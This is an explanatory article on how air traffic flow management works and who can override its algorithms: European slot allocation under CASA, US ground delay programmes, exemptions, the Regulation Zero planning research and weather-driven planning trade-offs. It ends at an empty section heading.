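# Human override authority in algorithmic air traffic flow management

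## What flow management does and who can overrule it

Air traffic flow management keeps the number of flights within what airports and airspace can handle. It works months to minutes ahead, mostly by holding aircraft at the gate or rerouting them. Computers count and schedule the flights using figures that people supply. People can override the result by replacing it, changing it or setting it aside.

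The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines air traffic flow management in its manual on the subject. The *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM) Toolkit* (2026) from CANSO, the trade association of air traffic control providers, reproduces the definition, which sets two tasks: to make the fullest possible use of air traffic control, and to keep traffic "compatible with the capacities declared by the appropriate ATS [air traffic services] authority". These tasks conflict, because holding back too many flights wastes runway time, while holding back too few sends controllers more aircraft than they can safely keep apart.

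ICAO's rules require flow management wherever demand at times exceeds declared capacity, or is likely to. An earlier guide, CANSO's *Implementing Air Traffic Flow Management and Collaborative Decision Making*, lists signs that a control unit needs flow management but lacks it: aircraft circling for long periods, unmanageable traffic peaks, and controllers under constant stress and fatigue. Without flow management, controllers have to handle the surplus traffic in the air, one aircraft at a time.

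### One flight, from plan to landing

Imagine a flight from Rome to London Gatwick, due to land at 08:38 on a foggy morning. (The numbers here and below are invented.)

Flow management starts long before anyone files a flight plan. In ICAO's manual, the strategic phase covers everything more than a week ahead, when planners compare airline schedules with expected capacity and allow for sports events, military exercises or the typhoon season. The pre-tactical phase runs from a week to a day ahead and produces a daily plan of the measures that managers expect to need. The tactical phase covers the day of operations.

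Some hours before departure, the airline files a flight plan giving the route, cruising level and departure time. In Europe the plan goes to the Network Manager, the central flow unit run by Eurocontrol, the continent's intergovernmental air traffic organisation. The Network Manager's computers estimate when the flight will enter each sector (a block of airspace under one team of controllers) and when it will reach Gatwick, then add it to the demand, which is the number of flights expected at each place in each hour. If fog cuts the number of landings Gatwick can accept in that hour below the demand, the flight gets a later take-off time, called a slot.

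The Rome tower then has to fit that slot into its own queue, often with the help of a departure manager, a program that proposes a take-off sequence. After take-off, the flow manager loses most of its power over the flight. CANSO estimates that an aircraft can lose two to three minutes per hour of flight by slowing down, so the crew from Rome could absorb perhaps six minutes on the way. The flight has to spend the rest of the delay at the gate before departure or circling over Sussex.

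From here on, controllers are responsible for keeping individual aircraft apart. Under radar, the minimum separation at cruising height is typically five nautical miles horizontally or a thousand feet vertically. Controllers turn the flight, slow it, clear it to descend and, if necessary, put it in a holding pattern. Near the airport, an arrival manager, another sequencing program, proposes a landing order. The approach controller guides the aircraft into the landing sequence, and the tower controller clears it to land.

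Flow management regulates the number of flights, while controllers manage the spacing between pairs of aircraft, but the two roles overlap somewhat. A flow manager can ask for wider gaps between aircraft already flying, and controllers must then create them.

### Capacity and the measures that protect it

Capacity is closer to a professional judgement than to a physical property. According to CANSO, it depends on the design of the airspace, radar and radio equipment, the weather, and the number of controllers on shift, with their training and the workload they can bear. The *ATFM Policy Review* from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, distinguishes strategic capacity from operational capacity. Strategic capacity, in a definition proposed for ICAO's rules, is the most aircraft a unit can serve in a given period under normal conditions. Operational capacity is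 what the unit has available at a specific time, so fog over Gatwick reduces it without changing the strategic figure.

When demand exceeds capacity, CANSO advises managers to look for more capacity before they touch any flight. They can split a busy sector between two teams, bring in extra staff, borrow military airspace or change how the runways are used. If that falls short, they turn to flow measures, which mostly change when a flight operates or where it goes:

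- A ground delay programme gives each flight bound for a congested airport a later take-off time. An airspace flow programme does the same for flights bound for a congested piece of sky.
- Miles-in-trail fixes a minimum distance between successive aircraft crossing a boundary. It takes effect at once, but it loads work onto neighbouring units, and the required gap can grow as it passes back through several regions.
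- A minimum departure interval spaces out take-offs from one or more airports.
- "Cherry picking" delays only selected flights, by no more than 20 minutes, to flatten a peak of an hour or so.
- Rerouting moves flights sideways around a full sector, and level capping keeps them beneath it.
- A ground stop holds flights bound for the affected airport wherever they happen to be. A departure stop holds flights leaving it, and may send aircraft that are already taxiing back to the gate.

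The ground stop is the most drastic of these measures. CANSO wants managers to consider alternatives first if there is time. It notes that a ground delay programme normally follows, because releasing all the waiting aircraft together would recreate the problem.

### The scheduling problem

Behind most of these measures lies a problem that fits one general form. Let $x$ be a schedule, that is, a list of times $x_i$, one for each flight $i$. Then:

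$$\text{minimise}\quad w_1\,\text{Delay}(x) + w_2\,\text{Fuel}(x) + w_3\,\text{Noise}(x)$$

subject to

$$n_{r,t}(x) \le C_{r,t}\ \text{ for every resource } r \text{ and time window } t,$$

$$x_j - x_i \ge s_{ij}\ \text{ whenever flight } j \text{ follows flight } i \text{ on a runway},$$

$$x_i \ge e_i\ \text{ for every flight } i.$$

The top line is the objective. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the trade-offs between its terms, such as how much extra fuel is worth burning to spare a village some noise. The lines below are constraints, which can't be traded off. In the first, $n_{r,t}$ is the number of flights using a runway or sector in a given window and $C_{r,t}$ is its declared capacity. The second keeps a safe interval $s_{ij}$ between successive aircraft. The third prevents the schedule from giving a flight a time earlier than $e_i$, the earliest it can manage.

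An algorithm can search for the best $x$, but it does not choose the rest of the problem. People set the weights, and the schedule ignores anything given a weight of zero. People also declare the capacity and decide which flights the measure covers. They choose the length of the time window, which matters because a limit of 20 landings an hour permits all 20 in the first ten minutes, while a limit of five per quarter of an hour does not. The safe intervals come from separation rules that a flow manager may not relax.

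Fog at Gatwick shows how much these choices matter. Suppose 30 flights are due between 08:00 and 08:58, one every two minutes, with little traffic afterwards. The fog cuts landings from 30 an hour to 20, or one every three minutes. The first flight is on time, the second is a minute late, and the thirtieth is 29 minutes late, for a total delay of 435 minutes. The flight from Rome, twentieth in line, lands at 08:57 instead of 08:38.

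Suppose the manager judges that the airport can handle 24 landings an hour. The interval shrinks to two and a half minutes and total delay falls to about 218 minutes, half of what it was. A better algorithm could not have achieved this, because at 20 landings an hour there is nothing left to optimise. CANSO argues that flow management does not generate delay and only manages delay that the imbalance has made inevitable. That is right as long as the declared capacity is right. If the runway could have taken 24, half of the morning's delay arose because the declared capacity was too low.

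Suppose instead that the rate stays at 20, but the flight from Rome is carrying a donor organ and someone moves it up to the 08:39 landing time. It lands 18 minutes earlier and each of the six flights it overtakes lands three minutes later, so total delay is still 435 minutes. Reordering the queue never changes the total as long as the same landing times are filled and no flight gets a time before it can arrive. An algorithm that minimises only total delay therefore scores all such orders equally. A person has to supply any preference, through a weight, a fairness rule or an exception. Some operational systems assign slots by rule instead of searching for the best order. Europe's system assigns them in the order in which flights had planned to arrive.

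### Five kinds of override

People can step in at different points in this process, and who may do so depends on the point.

| Override | Example | Who may do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a recommendation | An approach controller lands two aircraft in the opposite order to the one the arrival manager proposes. | The controller, for individual aircraft; the local flow manager or network centre, for a proposed flow measure |
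| Changing an input | A flow manager cuts an airport's landing rate from 30 an hour to 20 because of fog. | The local flow manager, for local capacity; the network centre, for the settings of a wider measure |
| Exempting a flight | The network centre lets an air ambulance leave without delay. | The network centre; the local flow manager, where the measure is local |
| Suspending a measure | The fog lifts early and the centre cancels the rest of a ground delay programme. | The local flow manager or network centre that runs the measure |
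| Halting traffic | A tower stops all departures after an accident on the runway. | The controller, for an immediate danger; the local flow manager, briefly; the network centre, more widely; the head of the agency or a minister, for a whole country |

In terms of the formula, rejecting a recommendation discards $x$. Changing an input alters $C$ or a weight and reruns the algorithm. An exemption removes one flight from the problem and shifts its delay to the others. Suspending a measure removes the capacity limit it enforced. A ground stop temporarily sets the number of permitted arrivals to zero, which is why practitioners sometimes call it a "zero rate" measure.

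A controller's authority is immediate but narrow. A tower controller who sees a vehicle on the runway can hold a departure without anyone's permission. The controller is not as free to release a flight before its slot, because the slot may be protecting a sector hundreds of miles away that the controller cannot see.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, has set out the layers of authority above the controller in some detail. Its en route control centres and some of its terminal facilities have traffic management units, which manage flow locally. FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities* gives these units authority to direct traffic flows, but only in conjunction with the national Command Center or at its direction. Inside the Command Center, FAA's *Section 3. Line of Authority* puts each specialist under a traffic management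 officer, each officer under a national operations manager, and that manager under the head of the centre.

Under FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, a local facility may halt traffic on its own if every facility affected lies within its area and it expects the problem to last no more than 30 minutes. It must first consider alternatives and tell the Command Center, and it needs the Command Center's approval to extend the stop. The local facility can act first because it sees its own weather first. A longer stop starts to strand aircraft and crews at airports across the country, which the local facility can't monitor.

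Other regions divide the authority differently. Europe has local flow managers in its control centres and one Network Manager above them. Several Asia-Pacific countries work without a single regional centre. According to CANSO, each national provider balances traffic in its own area and exchanges data with the others under common principles. A flow manager who thinks a neighbouring country's measure is too strict has to persuade that country to relax it.

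An agency head or a minister can order traffic cut or stopped across a country for reasons the slot formula does not include, such as security. They do not assign slots and rarely have the information to do so. A pilot may depart from the rules in an emergency as far as safety requires, a power the crew of Avianca Flight 052 did not invoke in 1990.

### What the program covers and what people notice

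A formal specification is a precise written statement of what a system must do for each input it is expected to receive. A scheduler's specification might require it to give every flight plan with a valid route and departure time a slot no earlier than the time requested. Because the specification covers only expected inputs, a program can meet it and still do something useless, or stop, when it receives an input the specification's writers did not anticipate.

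Rules for people have the same gaps, but they usually include a provision for handling them. In its order on running air traffic facilities, the FAA (2019) instructs staff to "exercise good judgment" in situations the order does not adequately cover. A program has no equivalent provision, only whatever default its programmers wrote. Override in effect lets people use their judgment in situations the program does not adequately cover.

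An override works only if somebody notices the problem in time. That person needs what is usually called situation awareness, which the American engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1995 by three levels: perceiving what is going on around you, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For a flow manager on the foggy morning, the first level is seeing that landings have slowed and more aircraft are circling. The second is realising that the fog is thicker than in the forecast used to set the current landing rate. The third is working out that flights now leaving Rome will arrive to find the holding patterns full.

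Each level depends on the one before, and a manager can fail at any of them even with full legal authority. The third, projection, is the hardest for flow managers because they can hold back only aircraft that have not taken off, and the problems those aircraft will cause may be two hours away. Automation can help by doing the projection for them, but it can also leave them out of practice at checking it. Researchers have tested this possibility in experiments with automated advice.

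## Europe's slot allocation system and its exceptions

When Europe's Network Manager holds flights at the gate, a program called Computer Assisted Slot Allocation (CASA) works out their take-off times. CASA queues the flights for the congested place and gives each one a turn. People decide where to put a queue and how fast it moves, and they can make exceptions.

### From flight plan to slot

Eurocontrol's current procedure took effect on 4 November 2025. As Pierre (2025), in *ATFCM Operations Manual*, describes it, a slot comes about in six steps:

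1. A local flow manager expects too much traffic and agrees a measure with the Network Manager, which activates it. The measure has a location, a start and end time, and an entry rate, which may vary from one period to the next.
2. CASA builds an empty list of entry times for that location. Four hours at 28 flights an hour gives 112 of them, about two minutes apart.
3. CASA fills the list from the flight plans. Airlines don't apply for a slot, because filing a plan counts as the request. Each flight gets a provisional entry time, based on the order in which flights expect to reach the location.
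4. New plans keep arriving and CASA keeps recalculating, so the provisional time will probably change. A cancellation can move other flights forward.
5. Two hours before the flight is due to leave the gate, CASA sends the airline and the tower a take-off time. Other flights can no longer take that slot unless staff revise the whole measure or CASA finds the flight a better one.
6. Every minute from then until shortly before take-off, CASA looks for an improvement. The airline gets it automatically, unless it has asked to see proposals first and decide for itself.

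CASA also holds back a small number of entry times for flights whose plans change after they have received a slot. At rates of 20 to 29 flights an hour, it reserves one entry time an hour. Without this reserve, an airline that reported a late change could go to the back of a long queue. Airlines that file their plans late cannot use the reserve.

The queue is only partly first-planned, first-served. According to Pierre, CASA's "prioritization algorithm" is meant to minimise total delay, and when two flights compete for one entry time, the flight with the higher "priority factor" gets it. Network Manager staff can see each flight's factor in the slot list. The manual's description of the slot process gives no formula for the factor, so an airline can't check from that description why another flight went first.

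### Five flights and an air ambulance

Suppose a sector may accept 20 flights an hour, or one every three minutes, and five flights plan to enter between 10:00 and 10:05. Leave out the reserve and the priority factors. Hoang and Delahaye (2025), in *A Sequential Planning Framework for the Operational Reality*, write the first-planned, first-served rule as a formula. Let $\tau$ be the hourly rate, $\sigma = 60/\tau$ the gap in minutes, $s_0$ the first entry time on the list and $e_j$ the planned entry time of the $j$-th flight. Then

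$$m_j = \max\left\{m_{j-1}+1,\ \left\lceil \frac{e_j - s_0}{\sigma} \right\rceil\right\}, \qquad d_j = s_0 + m_j\sigma - e_j.$$

Here $m_j$ is the flight's position on the list, counting from zero, and $d_j$ is its delay. Each flight is given the first entry time it can reach or the one after the previous flight's, whichever is later. The flight due at 10:02 could reach the 10:03 entry time, but the flight ahead already has it, so it waits until 10:06.

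The example now includes a medical flight that plans to enter at 10:03. The table gives each flight's entry time, with its delay in minutes in brackets.

| Planned entry | Without the medical flight | Medical flight queues | Medical flight is exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10:00 (0) | 10:00 (0) | 10:00 (0) |
| 10:01 | 10:03 (2) | 10:03 (2) | 10:06 (5) |
| 10:02 | 10:06 (4) | 10:06 (4) | 10:09 (7) |
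| 10:03, medical | – | 10:09 (6) | 10:03 (0) |
| 10:04 | 10:09 (5) | 10:12 (8) | 10:12 (8) |
| 10:05 | 10:12 (7) | 10:15 (10) | 10:15 (10) |
| Total for the other five | 18 | 24 | 30 |

The exempted medical flight adds a total of 12 minutes of delay to the other five flights. Six of those minutes would occur even without the exemption, because the queue has a sixth aircraft. The exemption moves the other six from the medical flight to the two flights it overtakes.

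This assumes that the exempt flight uses up an entry time. If staff admit it in addition to the queued flights instead, the other five keep their 18 minutes, but the sector receives more traffic than its declared rate. An exemption therefore either delays other flights or reduces the safety margin.

Cancellations reduce delay for other flights. If the 10:01 flight drops out of the original five early enough, the three flights behind it each move up by three minutes. Total delay for the remaining four falls from 16 minutes to seven, which is why the manual urges airlines to cancel unwanted flight plans as soon as they can.

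### What EU law requires

*Commission Regulation (EU) No 255/2010* is the legal basis for the queue. EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, lists it as in force and amended, with a current consolidated version dated 11 December 2017. Eurocontrol's 2025 manual still includes it among its governing rules.

The regulation includes both tasks from ICAO's definition of flow management. It also requires slots to follow the planned order of entry into the congested location, unless "specific circumstances" call for another priority rule. Any such rule must be formally agreed and must benefit the European network. This exception can cover CASA's priority factor if the parties have formally agreed to it.

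The other duties fall on whoever holds the relevant information or control:

- Air traffic control units must report their capacities, sector plans and anything else that may affect traffic.
- Airlines must file exactly one plan per flight. A second plan for the same flight could otherwise hold a second place in the queue.
- The departure tower must include the slot in the flight's clearance, and must refuse take-off to a flight whose plan the Network Manager has suspended.
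- Member states must ensure a safety assessment before any significant change to flow management systems or procedures, and must lay down "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaches.

### Who gets an exemption

The regulation leaves the grounds for exemption to ICAO's European procedures. An airline claims special status through a code in the flight plan. The codes for heads of state, search and rescue, fire-fighting and life-critical medical evacuation exempt a flight automatically. Another code covers flights that a state authority has specifically approved, and this is the code for medical flights that are not life-critical.

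States grant the exemptions and publish the procedure for requesting them, and the Network Manager counts how many each state grants. If a state's exemptions exceed 0.6% of its annual departures, the Network Manager notifies the state, which must then send the European Commission a detailed report. A state with 500,000 departures a year could grant up to 3,000 exemptions without being notified.

The annual count is a fairly weak check on misuse. It can show that a state is generous with exemptions overall, but it can't identify an individual false claim, such as a business jet using the code for ambulance flights. A state below the threshold doesn't have to report on its exemptions to the Commission. Catching individual false claims depends on national authorities and the penalties they have set.

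If 80% or fewer of an airport's departures keep to their slots over a year, the control unit there must explain the failures and report what it has done about them. The Network Manager also checks for missing and duplicate flight plans, and the airline must account for each one.

### What staff can change by hand

The largest manual decision is whether to impose a measure at all. The Network Manager and the local flow manager are supposed to consult the affected airlines and airports and then agree. If they can't agree, according to Pierre, the local flow manager makes the final decision on a measure in that manager's area. Persistent disagreement goes to higher management. Level caps and reroutes that affect several areas remain the Network Manager's responsibility.

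Once a measure is running, the Network Manager's staff can revise or cancel it. Before a revision takes effect, the flow manager uses a settings panel to choose which flights it may affect, how much their slots may improve or worsen, and how ready a flight must be to benefit. A cut-off set for each airport prevents flights that are about to leave the gate from receiving revised slots.

Staff can also give a single flight a different slot. According to the manual, this normally happens only after the parties agree. The agreement doesn't cover the other flights in the queue, some of which may have to wait longer because of it.

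At airports with a suitable data link, tower controllers can request ten more minutes for an aircraft that develops a problem while taxiing. The system decides on the request without needing staff at the network centre. It grants the extension only if it finds a free slot within the next 20 minutes, and only three times an hour per airport. After that it offers the first available slot, however late.

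Frequent slot changes can be disruptive, because each one triggers messages to an airline and a tower that may already have planned around the old slot. Hoang and Delahaye report that Eurocontrol advises staff against unnecessary slot changes once many messages have gone out. They also report that local flow managers' rapid updates to measures doubled between 2022 and 2023, which made the daily plan harder for airlines to rely on.

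### Strikes, fog and lost control centres

The normal queue works badly when most of the capacity disappears, because many of the flights in it will never operate. During a strike, the Network Manager can suspend flights instead of delaying them. An airline then has to confirm that it still intends to fly.

Flow managers can use a similar test for long delays. Suppose they set a threshold of 60 minutes and CASA calculates a delay of 75. The airline receives a provisional take-off time and has 20 minutes to accept it. If the airline doesn't reply, the flight stays suspended and the slot goes back into the pool.

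Pierre's manual has separate procedures for low visibility, de-icing and short spells of bad weather at airports, and for strikes in France, Greece and Italy. Another procedure gives priority to repositioning aircraft that have diverted. The plan for losing the Brussels control centre begins with a phase called "Clear Sky". It then restores some service to Charleroi, Liège or Ostend airports before full recovery.

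EU law requires published procedures for "critical events", meaning crises that involve a major loss of capacity, a major imbalance between capacity and demand, or a major failure in the flow of information. The procedures must cover who coordinates with whom, how to limit access to the affected area, when different priority rules apply and how to recover. Airlines must have a say in preparing them, including in any change to the order of the queue, so some arguments about who goes first can be settled before a crisis begins.

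### How a sound measure causes trouble elsewhere

A local flow manager can set exactly the right rate for one sector and still make the network worse. Suppose a sector over France can take 40 flights an hour and expects 50 between 10:00 and 11:00. A cap of 40 pushes the last ten past 11:00, when the sector has room for them. All ten then continue to a sector over England, half an hour further on. It can also take 40 an hour, and was expecting 38 between 11:30 and 12:30. It now gets 48. (These numbers are invented.)

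The manager in England may respond with another measure, which changes the traffic again, possibly including flights that the French manager was counting on. *Regulation Zero 2* (Hoang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of thunderstorms over Central Europe, where Munich, Vienna and Zurich might each restrict traffic separately. Each unit plans from its own estimate of demand, and every new measure makes the other units' estimates less accurate.

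CASA adds to the problem when a flight is subject to several measures, because it gives the flight the longest of the delays and forces it into the other queues with that delay. If the French measure alone would delay a flight by ten minutes and fog at Gatwick delays it by 25, the flight enters the French sector 25 minutes late. The French manager designed the measure around a ten-minute delay, so the extra aircraft may arrive in the middle of another peak.

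Hoang and Delahaye also show that the order in which managers apply measures can change the resulting traffic. A cap on one sector changes which flights are left for the next cap to delay. CASA applies the caps together and settles the conflicts afterwards.

### Automating the design of measures

Hoang and Delahaye work at the École Nationale de l'Aviation Civile, the French civil aviation university. Their program, Regulation Zero, is named after "regulation", the European term for a flow measure. It designs the measures, and a first-planned, first-served queue assigns the individual slots. The 2026 version has co-authors from Eurocontrol's research centre.

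The program first picks a hotspot, which is a sector with more traffic than it can handle. It groups the flights there by the other sectors they cross, then tries various entry rates for the most promising groups. For each trial, it runs the queue, calculates the delays and checks the effect across Europe. It then applies a measure, updates the traffic and looks for the next hotspot.

It chooses a good sequence of measures using Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaZero also use. The search simulates many sequences and spends more time on those that have scored well. It can accept a measure that makes matters slightly worse if that allows a better one later.

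Both papers score a plan by adding up overload and delay:

$$J = 10\sum_{v,t}\max(0,\ D_{v,t}-C_{v,t}) + \sum_f d_f.$$

$D_{v,t}$ is the number of flights entering sector $v$ during the hour that starts at quarter-hour $t$, $C_{v,t}$ is the sector's capacity for that hour, and $d_f$ is the delay to flight $f$ in minutes. A lower score is better, and one excess entry counts as much as ten minutes of delay. Because the hours overlap, one surplus flight can count as up to four excess entries.

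The October 2025 paper compared Regulation Zero with simulated annealing on 23,089 planned European flights from 23 July 2023. Simulated annealing is a standard search method that adjusts the delays of individual flights without keeping to a queue. Over the whole day, Regulation Zero improved the score by 9,888 points, compared with 6,452 for simulated annealing. Simulated annealing did better on shorter problems, improving the score by 4,061 points over three hours and 4,157 over six, compared with 2,017 and 2,859 for Regulation Zero.

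In further runs for 18 and 29 July, Regulation Zero's whole-day plans removed only about 14% and 15% of the initial penalty, so most of the overload, as the paper measures it, remained. Considering only the worst hotspots also gave poorer results. When Hoang and Delahaye restricted the program to the three most severe hotspots at each step, the improvement on 23 July fell to 817, compared with 11,264 when it could consider 12.

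In April 2026, Hoang, Wang and colleagues tested an improved version on seven days from July and August 2023, each with 22,429 to 24,833 flights. The table gives the range across the seven days.

| | Regulation Zero 2 | Simulated annealing |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in score | 4,646–6,386 | 3,006–4,530 |
| Excess entries removed | 1,311–1,754 | 448–645 |
| Total delay (minutes) | 8,087–11,154 | 1,461–1,920 |
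| Flights delayed | 232–307 | 366–459 |
| Average delay per delayed flight (minutes) | 31–38 | about 4 |

Regulation Zero 2 scored between 41% and 99% higher, depending on the day, although the paper's text gives only 30–40%. It removed roughly three times as much overload but caused five to six times as much delay. It also concentrated that delay on fewer flights, so delayed passengers waited over half an hour on average.

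Whether this is a better plan depends heavily on the weight the objective gives each excess entry. Regulation Zero 2's plans score better on all seven days if each excess entry counts as ten minutes, but the same plans would score worse on all seven if it counted as six. Each program might find different plans if it searched with the new weight, but the paper's tests point the same way, since Regulation Zero 2 performed badly with a weight of two or four. People have to set this weight by deciding how many minutes of passengers' time are worth giving up to spare a controller one more aircraft.

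Hoang, Wang and colleagues also tried the obvious policy of capping each overloaded sector at its declared capacity, starting with the worst. This made the score worse on every day. On 5 August it produced 837,084 minutes of delay, compared with 8,567 for Regulation Zero 2, and still increased the overload. In their wider experiments, caps in French and Spanish airspace pushed much of the excess into British airspace. These results are good evidence that interactions matter, but they provide little evidence about human performance, since experienced flow managers don't cap every busy sector in turn.

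Another test removed the program's ability to look ahead, so it always chose the best immediate measure. With the same number of measures, the improvement fell by 52% to 73% on the four days tested. The researchers attribute the loss to interactions between measures. Some of it could reflect a less thorough search.

Neither paper compares its plans with the measures that flow managers used on those days, which the 2026 paper attributes to the researchers' having too little access to historical records. Both papers use the researchers' own slot allocator instead of CASA, and assume that traffic and capacity turn out as forecast. Regulation Zero also applies its measures one after another, while CASA applies them together, so a plan that works in the simulation could behave differently in operation. Hoang and Delahaye called the first version "fully compatible" with existing slot systems, but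 the second paper claims compatibility only "in principle".

The researchers present the program as decision support. In the 2026 tests it took two to two and a half hours to plan a day, so it is better suited to planning the day before than to responding to a sudden storm. People would still have to declare the capacities, set the penalty for overload and decide whether to open another sector instead of delaying flights. They would also have to judge whether it is fair to give a few hundred flights long delays, and Hoang, Wang and colleagues take no position on this. The slot formula does not account for exempt flights. Both papers propose letting flow managers use their knowledge of local traffic to steer the search, but neither tests this with flow managers.

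## US ground delay programmes in uncertain weather

Regulation Zero's tests assumed that capacity would match the forecast, but American flow managers can't rely on that when they plan a ground delay programme. A coast-to-coast flight takes off five or six hours before it lands, so the FAA's Command Center has to decide how long to hold it before knowing how many landings the airport can handle when it arrives. According to the FAA's *Traffic Management Initiatives*, the most common reason for a reduced landing rate is bad weather, such as low cloud and poor visibility.

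### Setting the arrival rate

The starting point is the airport arrival rate, the number of aircraft that an airport and its surrounding airspace can accept in any 60 consecutive minutes. FAA's *Chapter 10. Terminal Operations, Services, and Equipment* gives a simple formula for each runway:

$$\text{landings per hour} = \frac{\text{ground speed at the runway threshold (knots)}}{\text{spacing between arrivals (nautical miles)}}$$

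At 130 knots, a gap of 2.5 miles allows 52 landings an hour and a gap of four miles allows 32. Managers then reduce this rate to account for constraints such as crossing runways, awkward taxiways and noise restrictions, and add up the rates for the runways in use. They do this for each main runway configuration in four grades of weather, from visual approaches down to low visibility that requires more precise instrument landings. They review the results every February.

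Managers therefore have a standard rate for each grade of weather, but they still have to judge which grade will apply in four hours' time. FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) requires the Command Center to confer with the affected facilities, and with airlines where appropriate, to settle the arrival rates. The Command Center then decides whether to run a programme and at what rate. Newer editions have replaced that order, but FAA (2025) divides the work similarly. The airport's traffic management unit establishes the arrival rate with the tower and approach control, while the Command Center has final approval of any measure that affects more than one facility. The Command Center's director of system operations must approve any change to the rate on the day due to runway conditions or broken equipment.

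Besides the rate, managers in the American process also choose the programme's time window, the flights it covers and the exemptions, according to Hoang and colleagues. Aircraft already in the air are necessarily exempt. Managers may also exempt distant airports, because flights from there would have to take their delay while the forecast was still unreliable.

As in Europe, exempting some flights increases the delay for the rest. If 40 flights are due in an hour when the airport can land 30, and 10 of the 40 are exempt, only 20 landing slots remain for the other 30.

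### Ration-by-schedule, swaps and cancellations

An algorithm called ration-by-schedule allocates the slots. MITRE (2012), a research organisation that works for the FAA, describes it as assigning departure times according to flights' arrival times. The programme divides the reduced capacity into arrival slots, fills them in the order of the published schedule, and subtracts each flight's estimated flying time from its slot to get a departure time. Europe's CASA also uses a queue, but orders flights by their current plans.

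Allocating slots by schedule gives airlines a reason to report delays and cancellations honestly. If the program used each flight's latest estimate, an airline that reported a late aircraft would lose its place, so it would do better not to report the delay. Under ration-by-schedule, the airline keeps a claim to the slot even if the flight is late or cancelled. The FAA's older software, Groverjack, avoided this problem by ignoring schedule changes.

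An airline can then swap the slots of two of its flights in the programme, for example to let the one with more connecting passengers land first. The FAA requires the total delay to be the same after the swap. An airline can also cancel a flight and move another of its flights into the empty slot.

Sometimes the airline has no flight that can use the gap, and the Command Center runs a procedure called compression. Suppose an airport can land 15 aircraft an hour, or one every four minutes, and no flight can arrive before its scheduled time. Airline A cancels flight A1. (The example is invented, and delays in minutes are in brackets.)

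| Flight | Scheduled | First slot | If everyone moved up in order | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 09:00 | 09:00 (0) | 09:00 (0) | 09:00 (0) |
| A1 | 09:02 | 09:04 (2) | cancelled | cancelled |
| B2 | 09:04 | 09:08 (4) | 09:04 (0) | 09:04 (0) |
| C1 | 09:05 | 09:12 (7) | 09:08 (3) | 09:12 (7) |
| A2 | 09:07 | 09:16 (9) | 09:12 (5) | 09:08 (1) |
| D1 | 09:09 | 09:20 (11) | 09:16 (7) | 09:16 (7) |
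| Total | | 33 | 15 | 15 |

Airline A's other flight, A2, can't reach the airport by 09:04, so B2 takes that slot and airline A gets B2's old slot at 09:08, which moves A2 ahead of C1. Total delay would also be 15 minutes if the flights simply moved up in order, but compression gives airline A four more minutes of the benefit. C1 is no worse off than before the cancellation, but it misses an improvement it would have had if the flights had kept their order.

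The Command Center can overrule these choices. The 2014 order lets it refuse swaps when arrival rates are changing rapidly, when its staff are too busy, or, more broadly, whenever the national operations manager or traffic management officer considers refusal appropriate. If staff suspend swaps, they must tell the airlines and estimate when swapping will resume.

A tower or control centre with the right software can also obtain a later departure time for an individual flight. It has to ask the Command Center if it wants an earlier time, or if the software offers an unacceptably late one, which usually means at least two more hours of delay.

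The 2014 order gave managers two ways of assigning delays, one based on a table of delays and the other on available slots. FAA (2022) made the preferred option a combined method, the Unified Delay Program. NBAA, the trade association for American business aviation, reports that all ground delay programmes now use it.

### Why waiting on the ground is usually better

FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* lists limiting airborne holding as one purpose of ground delay programmes. An aircraft at the gate with its engines off burns hardly any fuel, but one in a holding pattern burns fuel continuously, and its crew must land or divert before the reserve runs too low. Controllers also have to keep circling aircraft apart. In 1990, Avianca Flight 052 ran out of fuel after long periods of holding on its way to New York.

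Managers have to impose ground delay in advance, based on a forecast, while airborne delay occurs only if the runway can't handle the traffic. A short queue in the air also keeps the runway in use when a flight arrives late, which matters because an unused landing slot can't be recovered. The cheapest plan may therefore include some airborne holding.

### A choice between two plans

Imagine an airport in morning fog. Forecasters expect the fog to clear either early or late, and managers must choose a plan before they know which. (All the numbers are invented.)

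The early plan releases flights in time for an early clearing. If the fog stays, the flights waste 1,000 minutes circling, at a cost of 3 per minute. The cautious plan holds flights for a late clearing. If the fog lifts early, the flights waste 1,500 minutes on the ground, at a cost of 1 per minute. Each plan wastes no minutes when its forecast is right.

Let $p$ be the chance that the fog clears late. The expected costs are

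$$\text{early plan: } 3 \times 1{,}000\,p = 3{,}000p, \qquad \text{cautious plan: } 1{,}500(1-p).$$

The cautious plan is cheaper when $3{,}000p > 1{,}500(1-p)$, or when $p$, the chance of late clearing, is more than one third. Above that threshold, managers should plan for late clearing even if early clearing is more likely.

If a minute in the air costs $k$ times as much as a minute on the ground, the threshold becomes

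$$p^* = \frac{1{,}500}{1{,}500 + 1{,}000k}.$$

| Cost of an airborne minute, relative to a ground minute | Cautious plan is cheaper when the chance of late clearing exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 13% |

If forecasters put the chance of late clearing at 30%, a manager who uses a ratio of 3 should pick the early plan and one who uses a ratio of 5 should pick the cautious plan, even though they agree about the weather. A bad morning doesn't prove that either chose badly. The early plan is the right choice at a ratio of 3, but it still goes wrong three times in ten and costs 3,000 each time.

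The example leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- **Plans in between.** Suppose a middle plan wastes 400 airborne minutes if the fog stays and 600 ground minutes if it lifts. At a ratio of 3, it beats both of the others when the chance of late clearing is between 25% and 43%.
- **Delay that would have happened anyway.** If the fog stays, flights have to wait somewhere. If each wasted minute in the air replaces a minute that the flight would otherwise have spent at the gate, the real loss is 2 per minute, and the threshold rises from 33% to 43%.
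- **Rising costs in the air.** A thousand minutes could mean 100 aircraft circling for ten minutes each, or 20 circling for 50 minutes each. The second is much worse, because some of those crews may have to divert.
- **Who pays.** An airline with most of its flights in the programme may want a different plan from one whose flights are mostly exempt.

The example also assumes that someone knows $p$. A forecaster who has seen hundreds of similar mornings might estimate it quite well, but the estimate is weaker for unusual weather. Safety is also hard to include, because a plan with a small chance of a fuel emergency can still have the lowest expected cost if it saves enough minutes at the gate. A manager can avoid this by setting a firm limit on airborne holding and comparing only the plans that stay within it.

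### Ground-holding models

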